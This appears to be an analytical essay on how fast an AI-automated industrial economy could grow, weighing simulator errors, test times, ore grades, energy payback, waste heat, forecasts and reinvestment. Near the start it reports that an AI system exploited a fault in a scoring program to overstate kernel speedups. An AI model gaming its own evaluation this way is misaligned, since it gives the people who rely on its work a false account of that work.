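Simulation can replace some prototypes, but every simulator contains errors, and a powerful search tends to find designs that benefit from them. If a simulator greatly overrates one design in a thousand, an engineer who tries ten designs will probably not test any of the overrated ones, but a program that tries 100,000 will test about a hundred and rank them near the top.

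An AI system can exploit faults in the tests of its designs, and this has happened even in software, where testing is much easier. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI said its AI system had written kernels that ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary ones. Outside programmers found that one of them was about three times slower, and Sakana admitted that the system had exploited a fault in the scoring program. Sakana could correct the fault and rerun the tests, but a machine builder who found a similar mistake after ordering castings would lose months.

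Thinking faster also doesn't shorten some tests. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one robot joint in 100 fails within a year, engineers have to run 299 joints for a year without a failure. For one in 1,000, they need almost 3,000 joints. They can shorten the test by running the joints hotter or under heavier loads, but then they need other tests to learn how heat and load affect wear. A rich automated economy could afford to test thousands of joints at once, but this would not shorten the test.

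Data on mechanical design is also scarcer than data on software. Programmers have published billions of lines of code, and a computer can run much of it to see whether it works. A widely used public collection of mechanical designs, released in 2019, has about a million shapes but little information about the loads on each part or whether the part broke. Manufacturers have better records but keep them secret. Their records of failures may also be poor, though designers need that information most.

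### Could better reasoning replace experiments?

People who expect fast progress reply that a better designer needs fewer prototypes. In the machine-tool example, AI that got the design right the first time would cut development to four months, which would save much more time than designing three prototypes instantly.

A battery experiment gives this reply some support. In 2020 researchers at Stanford, MIT and the Toyota Research Institute looked for a way to charge batteries in ten minutes without wearing them out. Testing all 224 charging schedules until the batteries failed would have taken more than 500 days. Their program predicted each battery's lifetime from its first 100 charges, used the results to choose which schedules to try next, and found good ones in 16 days. Part of the saving came from shorter tests, which were possible because the team already had records of similar batteries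 run until they failed. A new kind of battery would have no such records at first.

Current models may also be getting better at handling unreliable simulators. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes the newsletter Import AI, describes an experiment in which researchers broke a simulator in various ways. A few of the most powerful models measured where it was still accurate and adjusted their estimates, while older models and those with public weights did not do this at all. This ability would help identify designs that a simulator overrates, although somebody still has to build a real machine to check the simulator against.

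AI can also make experiments cheaper without reducing their number. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, connected to a robotic laboratory, had cut the cost of producing a protein by 40 percent. The work took more than 36,000 reactions over six rounds. This approach suits chemical reactions on small plates because a robot can run hundreds at once. Nobody can test gearboxes or chip factories that way, so the number of experiments matters much more for them.

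### How far each kind of design has gone

AI has progressed furthest in software. It does most of the coding at Anthropic, carries out many research tasks from a short prompt, and has contributed to a few central ideas at OpenAI, but people still do nearly all of the planning. Chips with AI-designed layouts and circuits are in mass production, though people chose their architectures, and the most ambitious AI-designed processor exists only as a design file. AI and older design software have optimised engine and robot parts that worked in tests. In factory planning, AI mainly helps people check and adjust their own layouts. There seems to be no published case yet in which AI decided what new production machine a factory needed and designed it, and the machine then went into regular use.

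## What energy, materials and building time allow

Building machines takes time, ore and energy, no matter who or what designs them. To get a growth rate of 0.79 a year for an automated American economy that reinvests everything, Binder assumes that new factories open instantly and that raw materials never get harder to extract.

### Waiting for factories

At today's interest rates, taking two years to build a factory adds only about 10 percent to its cost. But in an economy growing at a continuous rate of 0.79 a year, total output would grow almost fivefold before the factory opened.

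If *a* is the growth rate without delays and every new machine takes *T* years to start work, the actual growth rate *g* satisfies

*g* = *a* × e^(−*gT*)

With *a* at 0.79 and *T* at two years, growth falls to 0.37. The full calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a smaller drop, because only about half of the capital is buildings and other structures, and equipment arrives sooner.

| Delay for structures | Growth if equipment has no delay | Growth if equipment takes six months |
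|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Three months | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Six months | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| One year | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Two years | 0.49 | 0.46 |

These delays are averages over all the materials in a building. Builders add materials throughout the job, so the average delay is only about half the construction time. The bottom row therefore describes factories that take about four years to build, while most now take one or two. Tesla's Shanghai factory took 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could finish most factories in three to six months.

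Some of the long waits in industry today are due to queues. Buyers of large power transformers wait years, but *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that the work itself takes about three months. Other waits are due to physical processes, such as the roughly two weeks precast concrete needs to cure and the roughly 90 days a silicon wafer takes to pass through an advanced chip factory. Binder also assumes that permits take no time, but whether that happens depends more on governments than on engineering.

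The faster the growth, the more delays slow it. If better designs doubled *a* in the example above, growth would rise from 0.37 to only 0.54. Even so, the slowest case in the table is a doubling every 18 months, so construction time alone would not prevent explosive growth.

### Poorer ores

Miners generally take the richest ore first, so a growing economy has to dig up more rock for each tonne of metal. Copper is the most worrying of the common metals. Its average ore grade has fallen from about 2 percent in 1900 to 0.5 percent today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's machines and buildings would mean mining about that much again.

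| Size of the economy | Copper in the next ore | Mining equipment needed per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5% | 1 |
| Twice as large | 0.37% | 1.4 times |
| Five times | 0.25% | 2 times |
| Ten times | 0.15% | 3.3 times |

The last column assumes that halving the ore grade doubles the work. These increases in work barely affect growth, because mining is a small part of the economy. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, growth falls only from 0.79 to 0.75 even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines need twenty times as much equipment. With more realistic figures, all metals and minerals together subtract about 0.02 from growth over the first several doublings.

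Copper might still run out. People have mined about 800 million tonnes, so a stock ten times as large would need roughly 7 billion tonnes more. Estimates of total resources, including undiscovered deposits, are only 5 to 6 billion tonnes. Ordinary rock contains more, but below a grade of about 0.1 percent the copper atoms sit inside the crystals of other minerals, and freeing them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

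An economy that grew tenfold would therefore have to replace copper in much of its wiring, probably with aluminium, which makes up about 8 percent of the Earth's crust. An aluminium cable needs 1.6 times the cross-sectional area of a copper one but weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large. Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity, so replacing copper would increase demand for power.

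Some rarer metals are harder to replace. Dysprosium, for example, helps strong magnets keep working at high temperatures. Ferrite magnets contain no dysprosium but store about a tenth as much magnetic energy, so robots that used them would probably need bulkier motors. Iron is abundant and matters far more to a machine-building economy.

### Running out of oil

People have used about half of the world's recoverable oil, and roughly 1,500 billion barrels remain. Binder estimates that about 500 billion barrels went into building today's machines and structures. Building the same amount again would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including transport and other uses during construction.

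The remaining oil would allow the capital stock to reach two and a half to three times its present size. An economy that doubled every year would reach that limit in less than two years. A stock five times as large as today's would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels of oil. Natural gas would last until the economy was about eight to ten times larger, and coal much longer, but burning that much coal would be catastrophic for the climate.

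Industry could instead run on electricity from solar panels and nuclear plants. Electric motors waste less energy than engines, so total electricity demand would rise by only about 40 percent, but the panels, plants and batteries would require a lot of capital.

| Energy source | Growth at 2023 costs | Growth at projected 2030 costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels, as now | 0.79 | |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas five times as costly to extract | 0.58 | |
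| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Solar with no storage | 0.61 | 0.68 |

Solar with batteries gives a doubling time of 1.9 years at 2023 costs, which is why Binder says electrification would bring doubling times closer to two years than one. Even 1.9 years may be too short, because the estimate includes only four hours of storage, which would not last a night.

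Binder gives an illustrative growth rate of 0.32 a year after delays, resource costs and household consumption. To represent both poorer ores and the switch to clean power, Binder doubles the equipment that mines and wells need instead of using these electrified rates. This gives 0.70 a year before delays and consumption. Starting from 0.45 and making similar deductions would leave roughly 0.2, or a doubling every three to four years, which is at the lower edge of what this literature calls explosive.

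### Energy payback time

A power source's energy payback time is how long it takes to generate as much energy as it took to build. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days.

Suppose a field of 1,000 such panels uses all its electricity to make more panels. It produces 10,000 megajoules a day, enough for 100 new panels, so it grows by 10 percent a day. This growth rate is 1 divided by the payback time, and better robots or cheaper steelworks could not raise it unless they also reduced the energy needed to make a panel. If the field grew by 5 percent a day, new panels would take half of its electricity and leave the rest for other uses.

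An energy technology has to grow more slowly than this limit if it is to reduce greenhouse gas emissions while it expands (No Tech Magazine, *Energy cannibalism*, 2012). The solar industry seems to have exceeded it for years. *Global solar photovoltaic industry is likely now a net energy producer* (Golden, 2013) reported a Stanford finding that the world's solar panels had probably only just begun to generate more electricity than the industry was using to grow. Fossil fuels had supplied most of the shortfall, but an economy running entirely on solar power would not have them to draw on.

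In a later part of the series, Binder calculates payback times for each industry, counting everything its suppliers use. In an economy running on today's solar panels, the payback time for electricity is about 1.6 years, which limits the growth rate to 0.64 per year. The payback time is about four weeks for machine tools and under three weeks for steel. Power generation is therefore by far the tightest limit on growth and the most useful thing to improve.

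### Solar panels that last a year

Today's solar panels are heavy mainly because they have to survive outdoors for decades, which would matter little in an economy that doubled every few months. Binder therefore worked out a solar power system that would last only one year:

- **Panels:** a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which machines would unroll over the ground and staple down. An ordinary glass panel weighs more than 10 kilograms per square metre.
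- **Storage:** batteries that turn iron ore into iron when they charge and let it rust when they discharge.
- **Transmission:** bare aluminium cables on steel towers.

With storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission, the payback time is about ten days if each material takes as much energy to make as it does now. It would be just over three days if each took only the thermodynamic minimum.

The energy needed to make factories lengthens the payback time. An aluminium smelting cell has to run for about 16 days before it has used as much energy producing metal as it took to make the cell. That hardly matters if the cell works for years, but at this growth rate the average factory would be less than three weeks old. Including factories adds about eight days to the payback time, for a total of nearly 19 days and a doubling time of 13 days. Allowing for the time needed to build the factories and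 process the materials raises the doubling time to 16 days.

Binder tried four versions, with and without storage and long-distance transmission. Doubling times stayed between about ten days and a month, even when every shipment took up to twelve days. With factories as heavy as today's, the version with both would take 32 days to double, not counting delays.

Several components do not yet exist at the necessary scale or quality. The film relies on two stacked layers of perovskite, a family of light-absorbing crystals. Laboratory cells of this kind have reached 28 percent efficiency, but manufacturers do not make them in large quantities. The battery needs an iron-based catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, and a year is 8,760 hours. Binder also relied on Claude to help design the system, work out how light the factories could be and estimate how long they would take to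 build. The calculation is good evidence that energy does not rule out doubling times of weeks, but the design is far from tested.

Materials would become a problem later. A world that ran on 100 terawatts of these panels, about five times its present energy use, would need more caesium and iodine than current reserves contain. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, and a different perovskite might avoid the need for caesium.

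Binder thinks robots and chips could limit growth more than electricity does, because their supply chains are longer. If the economy doubled every 16 days and a chip spent 90 days in the factory, demand would grow about fiftyfold before the chip was finished. Even if AI cut production to 30 days, demand would nearly quadruple in that time. Doubling in weeks is therefore much more plausible for solar fields than for the machines that would build them.

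### Algae and very small machines

Living things show that physics allows much faster reproduction. The fastest algae and related bacteria double every couple of hours in good conditions. Duckweed, a small floating plant, doubles in one to five days.

The comparison favours organisms, because most of them start with materials that are nearly ready to use. Animals and many microbes eat compounds that other organisms have already made, while industry has to crush and smelt rock. Producing a tonne of copper means processing about 200 tonnes of rock. By one rough estimate, an organism needs about 1 megajoule per kilogram to turn its materials into more organism, while machines need about 100 megajoules per kilogram.

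Algae and duckweed weaken this objection, since they make their own food from sunlight. But they get carbon dioxide from the air or water and minerals that are already dissolved, and they do not have to produce steel, carry electricity or hold up a roof. Machines that consumed living matter could gain some of biology's speed, but only briefly. All the living matter on Earth has a dry weight of about a trillion tonnes, roughly the same as everything people have built, so consuming all of it would supply material for about one doubling.

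Nanotechnology, meaning machines with molecule-sized parts, might multiply as fast as algae and be as useful as machinery. Binder leaves it out of the main calculation but argues that it would face many of the same limits. Chemical bonds limit how much energy any battery can hold, and even a perfectly made wire needs enough metal to carry its current. An economy of tiny machines that stored power overnight and sent it long distances would still take weeks to double. If everything happened locally, energy might allow doubling in several days. Machines at the bottom of a pile would also get little light and could not easily shed heat.

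Shrinking ordinary machinery is a less exotic way to make it copy itself faster. An engineer commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimated that a machine shop could copy itself in about five weeks instead of a year, mostly by making everything five times smaller. Many processes speed up when parts travel shorter distances, though the engineer listed ovens and electric motors as exceptions. The small machines would also eventually have to build full-sized ones.

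### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put today's waste heat at about 0.04 watts per square metre, averaged over the Earth's surface. The greenhouse gases people have added trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, so waste heat contributes very little to global warming now.

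A hotter surface radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. In Balbi and Lingam's simple model, which balances the heat coming in against the heat going out, the average surface temperature in kelvin is

*T* = 288 × (1 + *Q*/238)^(1/4)

where *Q* is the waste heat in watts per square metre, 288 kelvin (15°C) is roughly today's temperature and 238 is the sunlight the Earth absorbs per square metre. A rise of 10°C needs a *Q* of about 35, or 870 times today's figure. That is a little under ten doublings, because 2^10 is 1,024.

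| Limit | Energy use compared with today | Doublings | Time if it doubles every year | Time if it doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat equals today's greenhouse effect from human emissions | 68 times | 6 | 6 years | 12 years |
| Binder's solar film covers all land | about 300 times | 8 | 8 years | 16 years |
| Waste heat warms the surface by 10°C | 870 times | 10 | 10 years | 20 years |
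| The surface reaches the boiling point of water | about 11,000 times | 13 | 13 years | 27 years |

The physicist Tom Murphy calculated that energy use would reach the last of these limits in just over 400 years if it kept growing at its past rate, according to UC San Diego Today. That rate works out at one doubling every 30 years. Murphy meant the calculation to show that such growth has to end, not as a prediction. Balbi and Lingam find that energy use growing at 1 percent a year would make a planet like Earth uninhabitable within about 1,000 years.

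The formula leaves out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, which traps more heat. Serious warming would therefore probably arrive one or two doublings earlier than the table shows. Even without these feedbacks, growth would have to stop well before the last row if people still lived on Earth and could influence the decision.

The amount of heat released also depends on the energy source. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, predict that heat will become the main limit on AI growth in the coming decades, but treat solar power as safe because it only redirects heat that was arriving anyway. Balbi and Lingam point out that solar panels can warm the planet by absorbing sunlight that the ground would have reflected. If a panel absorbs 90 percent of the sunlight in a desert where the sand absorbs 70 percent, and delivers 20 percent as electricity,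 the extra heat equals the electricity. A nuclear plant releases about three units of heat for each unit of electricity, including the heat from using it, so switching from nuclear to solar would allow one or two more doublings of electricity use for the same heat. Over darker ground, the panels might add hardly any heat.

Zhu and Zhu give no figure for how much heat the Earth could tolerate. By Balbi and Lingam's numbers, the limit is several doublings away, which could take centuries at ordinary growth rates or less than a decade in an industrial explosion. Production could still increase enormously before reaching it. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or between three and four doublings.

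Economists often answer arguments about physical limits by saying that people can get more value from the same resources. In *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, Malani uses simple economic and physical models to mediate between economists and natural scientists on this question. *Waste-heat and economic growth in the very long run* presents a model in which growth can continue indefinitely only if something is done about the waste heat. GDP might keep rising through better medicine or entertainment, but heavy industry has less room to improve. The best iron and aluminium plants already use about twice the theoretical minimum energy, so perfect efficiency would only double the amount of metal they could make from the same energy.

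Industry could also move into space, which would keep its heat away from Earth. But space has no air or water to carry the heat off, and Zhu and Zhu expect large orbital data centres to need radiators spanning several square kilometres. Rocket launches would also add some heat on Earth, so each data centre would have to run long enough to offset the heat from its own launch.

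## When it could begin and how soon it would show

Binder's growth rates apply only after full automation. Forecasting when such growth could begin means estimating three separate dates:

- when AI can do the mental work of production, such as research, engineering and management
- when machines can do the physical work, from mining to repairs
- when total output visibly jumps

Most people who hold the threshold claim expect them in that order. AI can spread much faster than robots, and robots are of little use until AI can control them. Output would come last because even a million capable robots would hardly affect a world economy that produces more than $100 trillion a year.

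In the Forethought podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill expect a similar order: first AI directing human workers, then robots and factories that multiply on their own, and much later machines that build things atom by atom. There could be one exception to the usual order. If AI-directed workers raised physical output tenfold, as Forethought estimates, output would jump before robots could do the work.

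### When AI could do the mental work

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, became known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. In November 2026, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sharply shortened the group's forecasts. Their main milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. All of the forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

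The main reason for the change was a report by METR, which assesses the risks of AI systems. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number, so outsiders cannot check it.

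Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. They then use several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Simulate AI progress and keep only the runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extend the trend in AI's judgement about which research to pursue | July to September 2027 |
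| Extend the trend in how much each gain on benchmarks speeds up research | July to December 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much AI users say it helps them | Mid-2028 |

The methods give fairly similar dates, but several rely on the same recent data from Anthropic, so they are not independent. The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also changed a lot. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the group expected less help from AI before that point. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. A large revision was reasonable, because METR measured the speed-up that the group had lowered its estimate of, but forecasts that change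 by years within twelve months could easily change again.

Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that Sentinel, another forecasting group, also brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

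Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such forecasts rely too much on benchmarks. Data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts predict. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could reliably complete grew far more slowly between June and October than in the *AI 2027* scenario.

In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) raises the objection that matters most for industry. METR's report is about automating AI research, and AI that excels at AI research might still need data from other fields before it could master them. If those data are slow to collect, a superhuman AI researcher could exist for years before AI could run a copper smelter. The data on smelting come from furnaces, and few companies publish them.

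### When machines could do the physical work

Forecasts about robots are scarcer, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* includes one as part of a broader survey. From mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026, the institute and its academic partners surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 people with an excellent forecasting record and 401 members of the public. Respondents estimated how likely each of several scenarios for 2030 was to be the closest match to reality.

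On average, economists gave a 14 percent chance to a scenario of rapid progress, in which robots can do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. They gave a 47 percent chance to moderate progress, in which robots can find their way around homes and do basic tasks.

Each scenario also describes what AI can do in offices and laboratories, so these are not purely forecasts about robots. The rapid one includes AI that matches a competent chief executive at running companies. Someone who expected very capable software but clumsy robots had to pick whichever scenario seemed closer. Economists may therefore think the chance of robots this capable by 2030 is well below 14 percent, or somewhat above it.

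Manufacturers would also need time to build the robots. In 2025 Epoch AI examined the supply of parts for humanoids and concluded that factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million a year by 2030 if demand surged. It also found that production of more established kinds of robot could double every 10 to 16 months. If the world makes 20,000 humanoids this year, reaching 10 million a year would take nine doublings, or 7.5 to 12 years at that pace. To get there by the end of 2030, production would have to double about every five months.

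That could happen from such a low starting point, since UBTech's new factory alone can make 10,000 humanoids a year. But UBTech sold fewer than a thousand full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, so the surge in demand has not started. Buyers may be waiting for robots that can do more. If so, when the surge starts depends more on progress in AI than on factory capacity.

A stricter test is whether AI systems could keep running and multiplying if people stopped working. Few forecasters have put a date on this. Capable humanoid robots would not be enough, because machines would also have to mine ore, mend power lines and produce the chips that control them. The survey's rapid scenario includes robots that do every task in autonomous factories, but it could hold even if people still produced some of what those factories buy.

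Physical work could be automated soon after mental work if AI engineers made robots improve much faster. It could also take well over a decade longer, because robots need practice on real equipment and the last repair jobs may be the hardest to automate. Forecasts for 2027 and 2028 are therefore weak evidence about when factories could run without people.

### How long output would take to double

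Even if machines could do all this work tomorrow, output would take several years to double, because today's economy mostly produces things like housing, meals and medical care, and comparatively few machines. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates this delay, starting with a simple model.

Investors build a robot economy alongside the existing one. Each year they put a fixed share *f* of GDP into it, and it reinvests everything it produces. If its own growth rate is *g*, its capital after *t* years, measured in years of GDP, is

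*K* = (*f*/*g*) × (e^(*gt*) − 1)

The United States has capital worth roughly three years of GDP. Binder counts total output as having doubled once the robot economy's output matches that of the existing economy, which takes

*t* = ln(1 + 3*g*/*f*) / *g*

With *g* at 0.6, the results are:

| Share of GDP invested in the robot economy | Years until total output doubles |
|---|---|
| 13% | 4.5 |
| 1% | 8.7 |
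| 0.1% | 12.5 |

The United States already spends about 13 percent of GDP on physical capital, so that is roughly the most investors could divert without cutting consumption. Halving that investment delays the result by little more than a year, because the robot economy needs only about one more doubling to catch up. Investing 130 times less delays it by only eight years.

The change would be easy to miss at first. With 13 percent of GDP invested, the robot economy would be 6 percent as large as the existing one after a year and 17 percent after two. It would reach 72 percent after four years and overtake the existing economy during the fifth.

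This model assumes that money can buy whatever the robot economy needs, but investors can't buy machines that nobody makes. Binder also simulates 71 American industries, each of which can produce only as much as its equipment allows. An imaginary planner chooses where to invest so that the economy reaches the mix of industries that grows fastest as soon as possible, while people keep consuming as much as they do today. Binder measures progress by the output of utilities, because every industry needs energy.

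| How plants operate | Energy output doubles | Reaches four times | Reaches eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now, with free labour | 4.1 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| As they do now, with robots and computers at central cost | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| Around the clock, with robots and computers at central cost | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

Machinery and metals grow much sooner, doubling within months, because the country makes so little of them compared with what rapid growth requires. Energy grows slowly because the industry is already large and power plants need a lot of capital. With factories running around the clock, there are about 20 million robots after four years. At Binder's rate of four workers per robot, they could do the work of about 80 million people, or roughly half the American workforce.

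The times in the table assume that new equipment starts work immediately. If it takes half a year to start, and the country saves half of its output, energy output doubles in 4.3 years even with plants running around the clock. The next doubling takes 2.3 years. With a one-year delay and only 30 percent saved, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Saving more than about 70 percent makes hardly any difference, because the industries that make machines cannot expand fast enough to use the money. Tearing down buildings for parts would shorten these times by a few months at most, since people still need most of the buildings and a house contains little that a steelworks could use.

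A doubling in 4.3 years means growth of about 17 percent a year, which is below the usual threshold for explosive growth. The next doubling would raise the growth rate to about 35 percent. So even in this fairly optimistic calculation, energy output would not grow explosively until several years after full automation.

Binder's model assumes a planner who makes better decisions than real investors would, and full automation that arrives everywhere at once. Early robot construction crews would probably be slower than experienced ones. But companies might have expanded their machine factories before the last jobs disappeared, which would shorten the wait. The later doublings look less secure than the first because the model assumes that today's methods stay in use. If industry still ran on oil, for example, oil would run short before energy output quadrupled.

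### Why economists expect so much less

Economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expect American GDP to grow by about 2.5 percent a year up to 2050. Their median forecast for the rapid scenario is only 3.5 percent a year, which would make GDP in 2050 about 25 percent larger than in their main forecast. Their 80 percent range for that scenario runs from 1 to 7 percent, far below explosive growth.

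The forecasters expect little by 2030 because robots that had only just become capable would not have had time to multiply. That does not explain their forecasts for 2050. If capital-goods industries were fully automated in 2030, energy output in Binder's central case would double by about 2034 and again by early 2037, thirteen years before 2050. GDP growing at 3.5 percent a year would take about twenty years to double once.

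The rapid scenario falls slightly short of full automation. Its robots can do "nearly all" industrial tasks, so the remaining tasks could still be weak links. The scenario also doesn't specify what the robots cost, and a robot that could do any factory job but cost $1 million a year to run would replace few workers. In this scenario, the economists expect 55 percent of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 62.6 percent in 2025. They evidently did not imagine machines replacing most workers, although Binder's calculation doesn't require that either.

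Some of the gap may also come from asking about GDP, which can grow slowly while physical output grows very fast. But the economists' written reasons suggest a deeper disagreement. They mention slow adoption, an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Some note that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth, which is weak evidence about an economy that can manufacture robots to do its work. Others say that robot factories take many years to build, though the institute's summary does not mention that robots might build them.

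So the survey is good evidence that economists expect modest growth, but it gives little reason to think they have examined self-reproducing capital and rejected it. Their 14 percent estimate for rapid progress may also be out of date, since the survey ended in February. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared earlier forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that even AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and their forecasts were just slightly too high.

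### Forecasts that came too early

Forecasts of automatic factories have usually been too early. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could. In the early 1970s M. Eugene Merchant, an engineer at the American machine-tool maker Cincinnati Milacron, expected fully automatic factories run by computers before the end of the century.

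Merchant was right about much of the equipment. By the 1980s, manufacturers could buy groups of computer-controlled machine tools with automatic transport between them. In 1984 Ramchandran Jaikumar of Harvard Business School compared 35 of these systems in the United States with 60 in Japan. The American systems made an average of 10 different parts each, and the Japanese ones 93. None of the American systems ran unattended, while 18 of the Japanese ones did. The hardware was similar, but the Japanese companies had engineers who kept improving the programs and removing causes of breakdowns. Merchant's forecast had left out most of this work, which the computers of the time could not do.

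A later forecast failed at an earlier stage. In Fourmilab's *Seventh Industrial Revolution*, John Walker, a co-founder of the software company Autodesk, wrote that self-copying molecular machines might arrive within ten years. The essay probably dates from about 1990, because it describes a virus 225 nanometres tall as less than a quarter the size of the smallest feature on a current processor. That feature would be about a thousandth of a millimetre, the same size as those on Intel's 486 processor, released in 1989.

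Walker calculated that a machine placing one atom a second would take far longer than the age of the universe to build a vacuum tube, which contains about 10^23 atoms. Machines that copied themselves could solve this problem, because 77 doublings turn one machine into more than 10^23. If each doubling took an hour, all 77 would take just over three days. Walker also pointed out that viruses and cells already contain molecular machines, so physics must allow such machines.

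The arithmetic is sound and the machines in cells are real, but neither indicates how long people would need to design the first artificial replicator. Walker treated designing one as the remaining task, and more than 35 years later nobody has done it. Binder's calculations have the same limitation, since they show only how quickly automated industry could grow once it exists.

Merchant's exact mistake seems less likely to recur, because AI can now write programs and diagnose many faults. These cases still suggest that forecasters tend to expect physical automation too early, although Todd's comparison suggests that recent forecasters underestimated how fast software would improve. A few well-known failures are a poor sample, but they are a reason to allow for a longer gap between AI that can do office work and factories that can run without people.

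### Early signs

Some measurements should change well before GDP does. The American figures for machinery come from the 2017 tables that Binder used.

| Sign | Latest value | What to expect if an industrial explosion is starting |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development at Anthropic that AI leads | 26% | Nearly all of it |
| Longest time a production line runs without people | Weeks | A year or more, including repairs |
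| Industrial robots in use worldwide | About 5 million, up 9% in a year | Doubling every year or two |
| Machinery as a share of American output | About 1% | A rapid rise towards 17% |
| American investment in physical capital | About 13% of GDP | 40 to 50% of GDP |
| World electricity use | Growing by 3 to 4% a year | Growing by 15% a year or more |

AI's share of research is changing fastest. It was under 1 percent in February and has risen since. The number of industrial robots is growing 9 percent a year, so it doubles in about eight years. In Binder's simulation, machinery output rises years before energy output, so the earliest economic warning would come from monthly machinery figures.

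Several of these signs could be false alarms. A boom in data centres raises investment and electricity use even if people build every one of them, and a government could order more machine tools for a war. The evidence would be more convincing if machinery output rose by tens of percent a year while the number of people making, installing and repairing machines fell. FANUC America still expects its new robot factory to add jobs.

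## Whether people would invest in it, buy from it and permit it

Factories that could double in number every year would not necessarily do so. Their owners might prefer to consume what the factories make, or run out of customers. Governments and neighbours might refuse to allow more factories.

### Consuming now or growing faster

Suppose an automated economy would grow at 0.59 a year if it reinvested everything, which is Binder's figure after accounting for construction delays and rising resource costs. Suppose also that, after replacing worn-out equipment, it has 100 units of output a year to divide between consumption and growth.

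| Share reinvested | Growth rate per year | Consumption now | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth | 0.12 | 80 | 101 | 144 | 260 |
| Half | 0.30 | 50 | 90 | 219 | 955 |
| Nine-tenths | 0.53 | 10 | 29 | 142 | about 2,000 |

If people reinvest half instead of a fifth, they consume 30 units less at first, but within three years they consume more than they would have. Going from half to nine-tenths reduces their initial consumption by another 40 units, and it takes almost seven years for their consumption to overtake what it would have been at half.

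Economists usually compare such paths using a model that Frank Ramsey published in 1928, in which the best path is the one that gives people the most satisfaction over time. The best path depends on how impatient people are and on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them, which economists measure with the elasticity of marginal utility. If the elasticity is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of one more dollar, and if it is 2, the value falls to a quarter. A higher elasticity therefore gives people less reason to go without now for the sake of a much richer future. *The AI Industrial Explosion* cites estimates from about 1 to 2, and a survey of more than 200 economists whose answers averaged 1.35.

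Binder finds that with ordinary preferences of this kind, growth falls from 0.59 to about 0.32 a year, and the doubling time rises from 1.2 years to 2.2. People would then be consuming a little under half of what was left after replacements. They might consume more if they thought a war or another catastrophe could destroy their investments.

In the essay for AI Frontiers, Binder estimates faster growth. If an economy reinvested half its output, both the economy and the goods and services going to people would double every 20 months. That estimate seems to start from a growth rate of about 0.83 a year, before accounting for most of the delays and resource costs. At a rate of 0.59, reinvesting half would give a doubling time of 28 months.

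How much people save also depends on who owns the machines. Trammell and Korinek note that people who live on wages currently save less than people who live on capital, so automation could raise saving by moving income to owners. But some economists they cite expect retired people to hold most of the capital and spend it. Trammell and Korinek also show that if technology keeps improving, saving cannot fall fast enough to stop growth accelerating, unless people become much less willing to postpone consumption as they get richer.

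### Does competition force people to reinvest?

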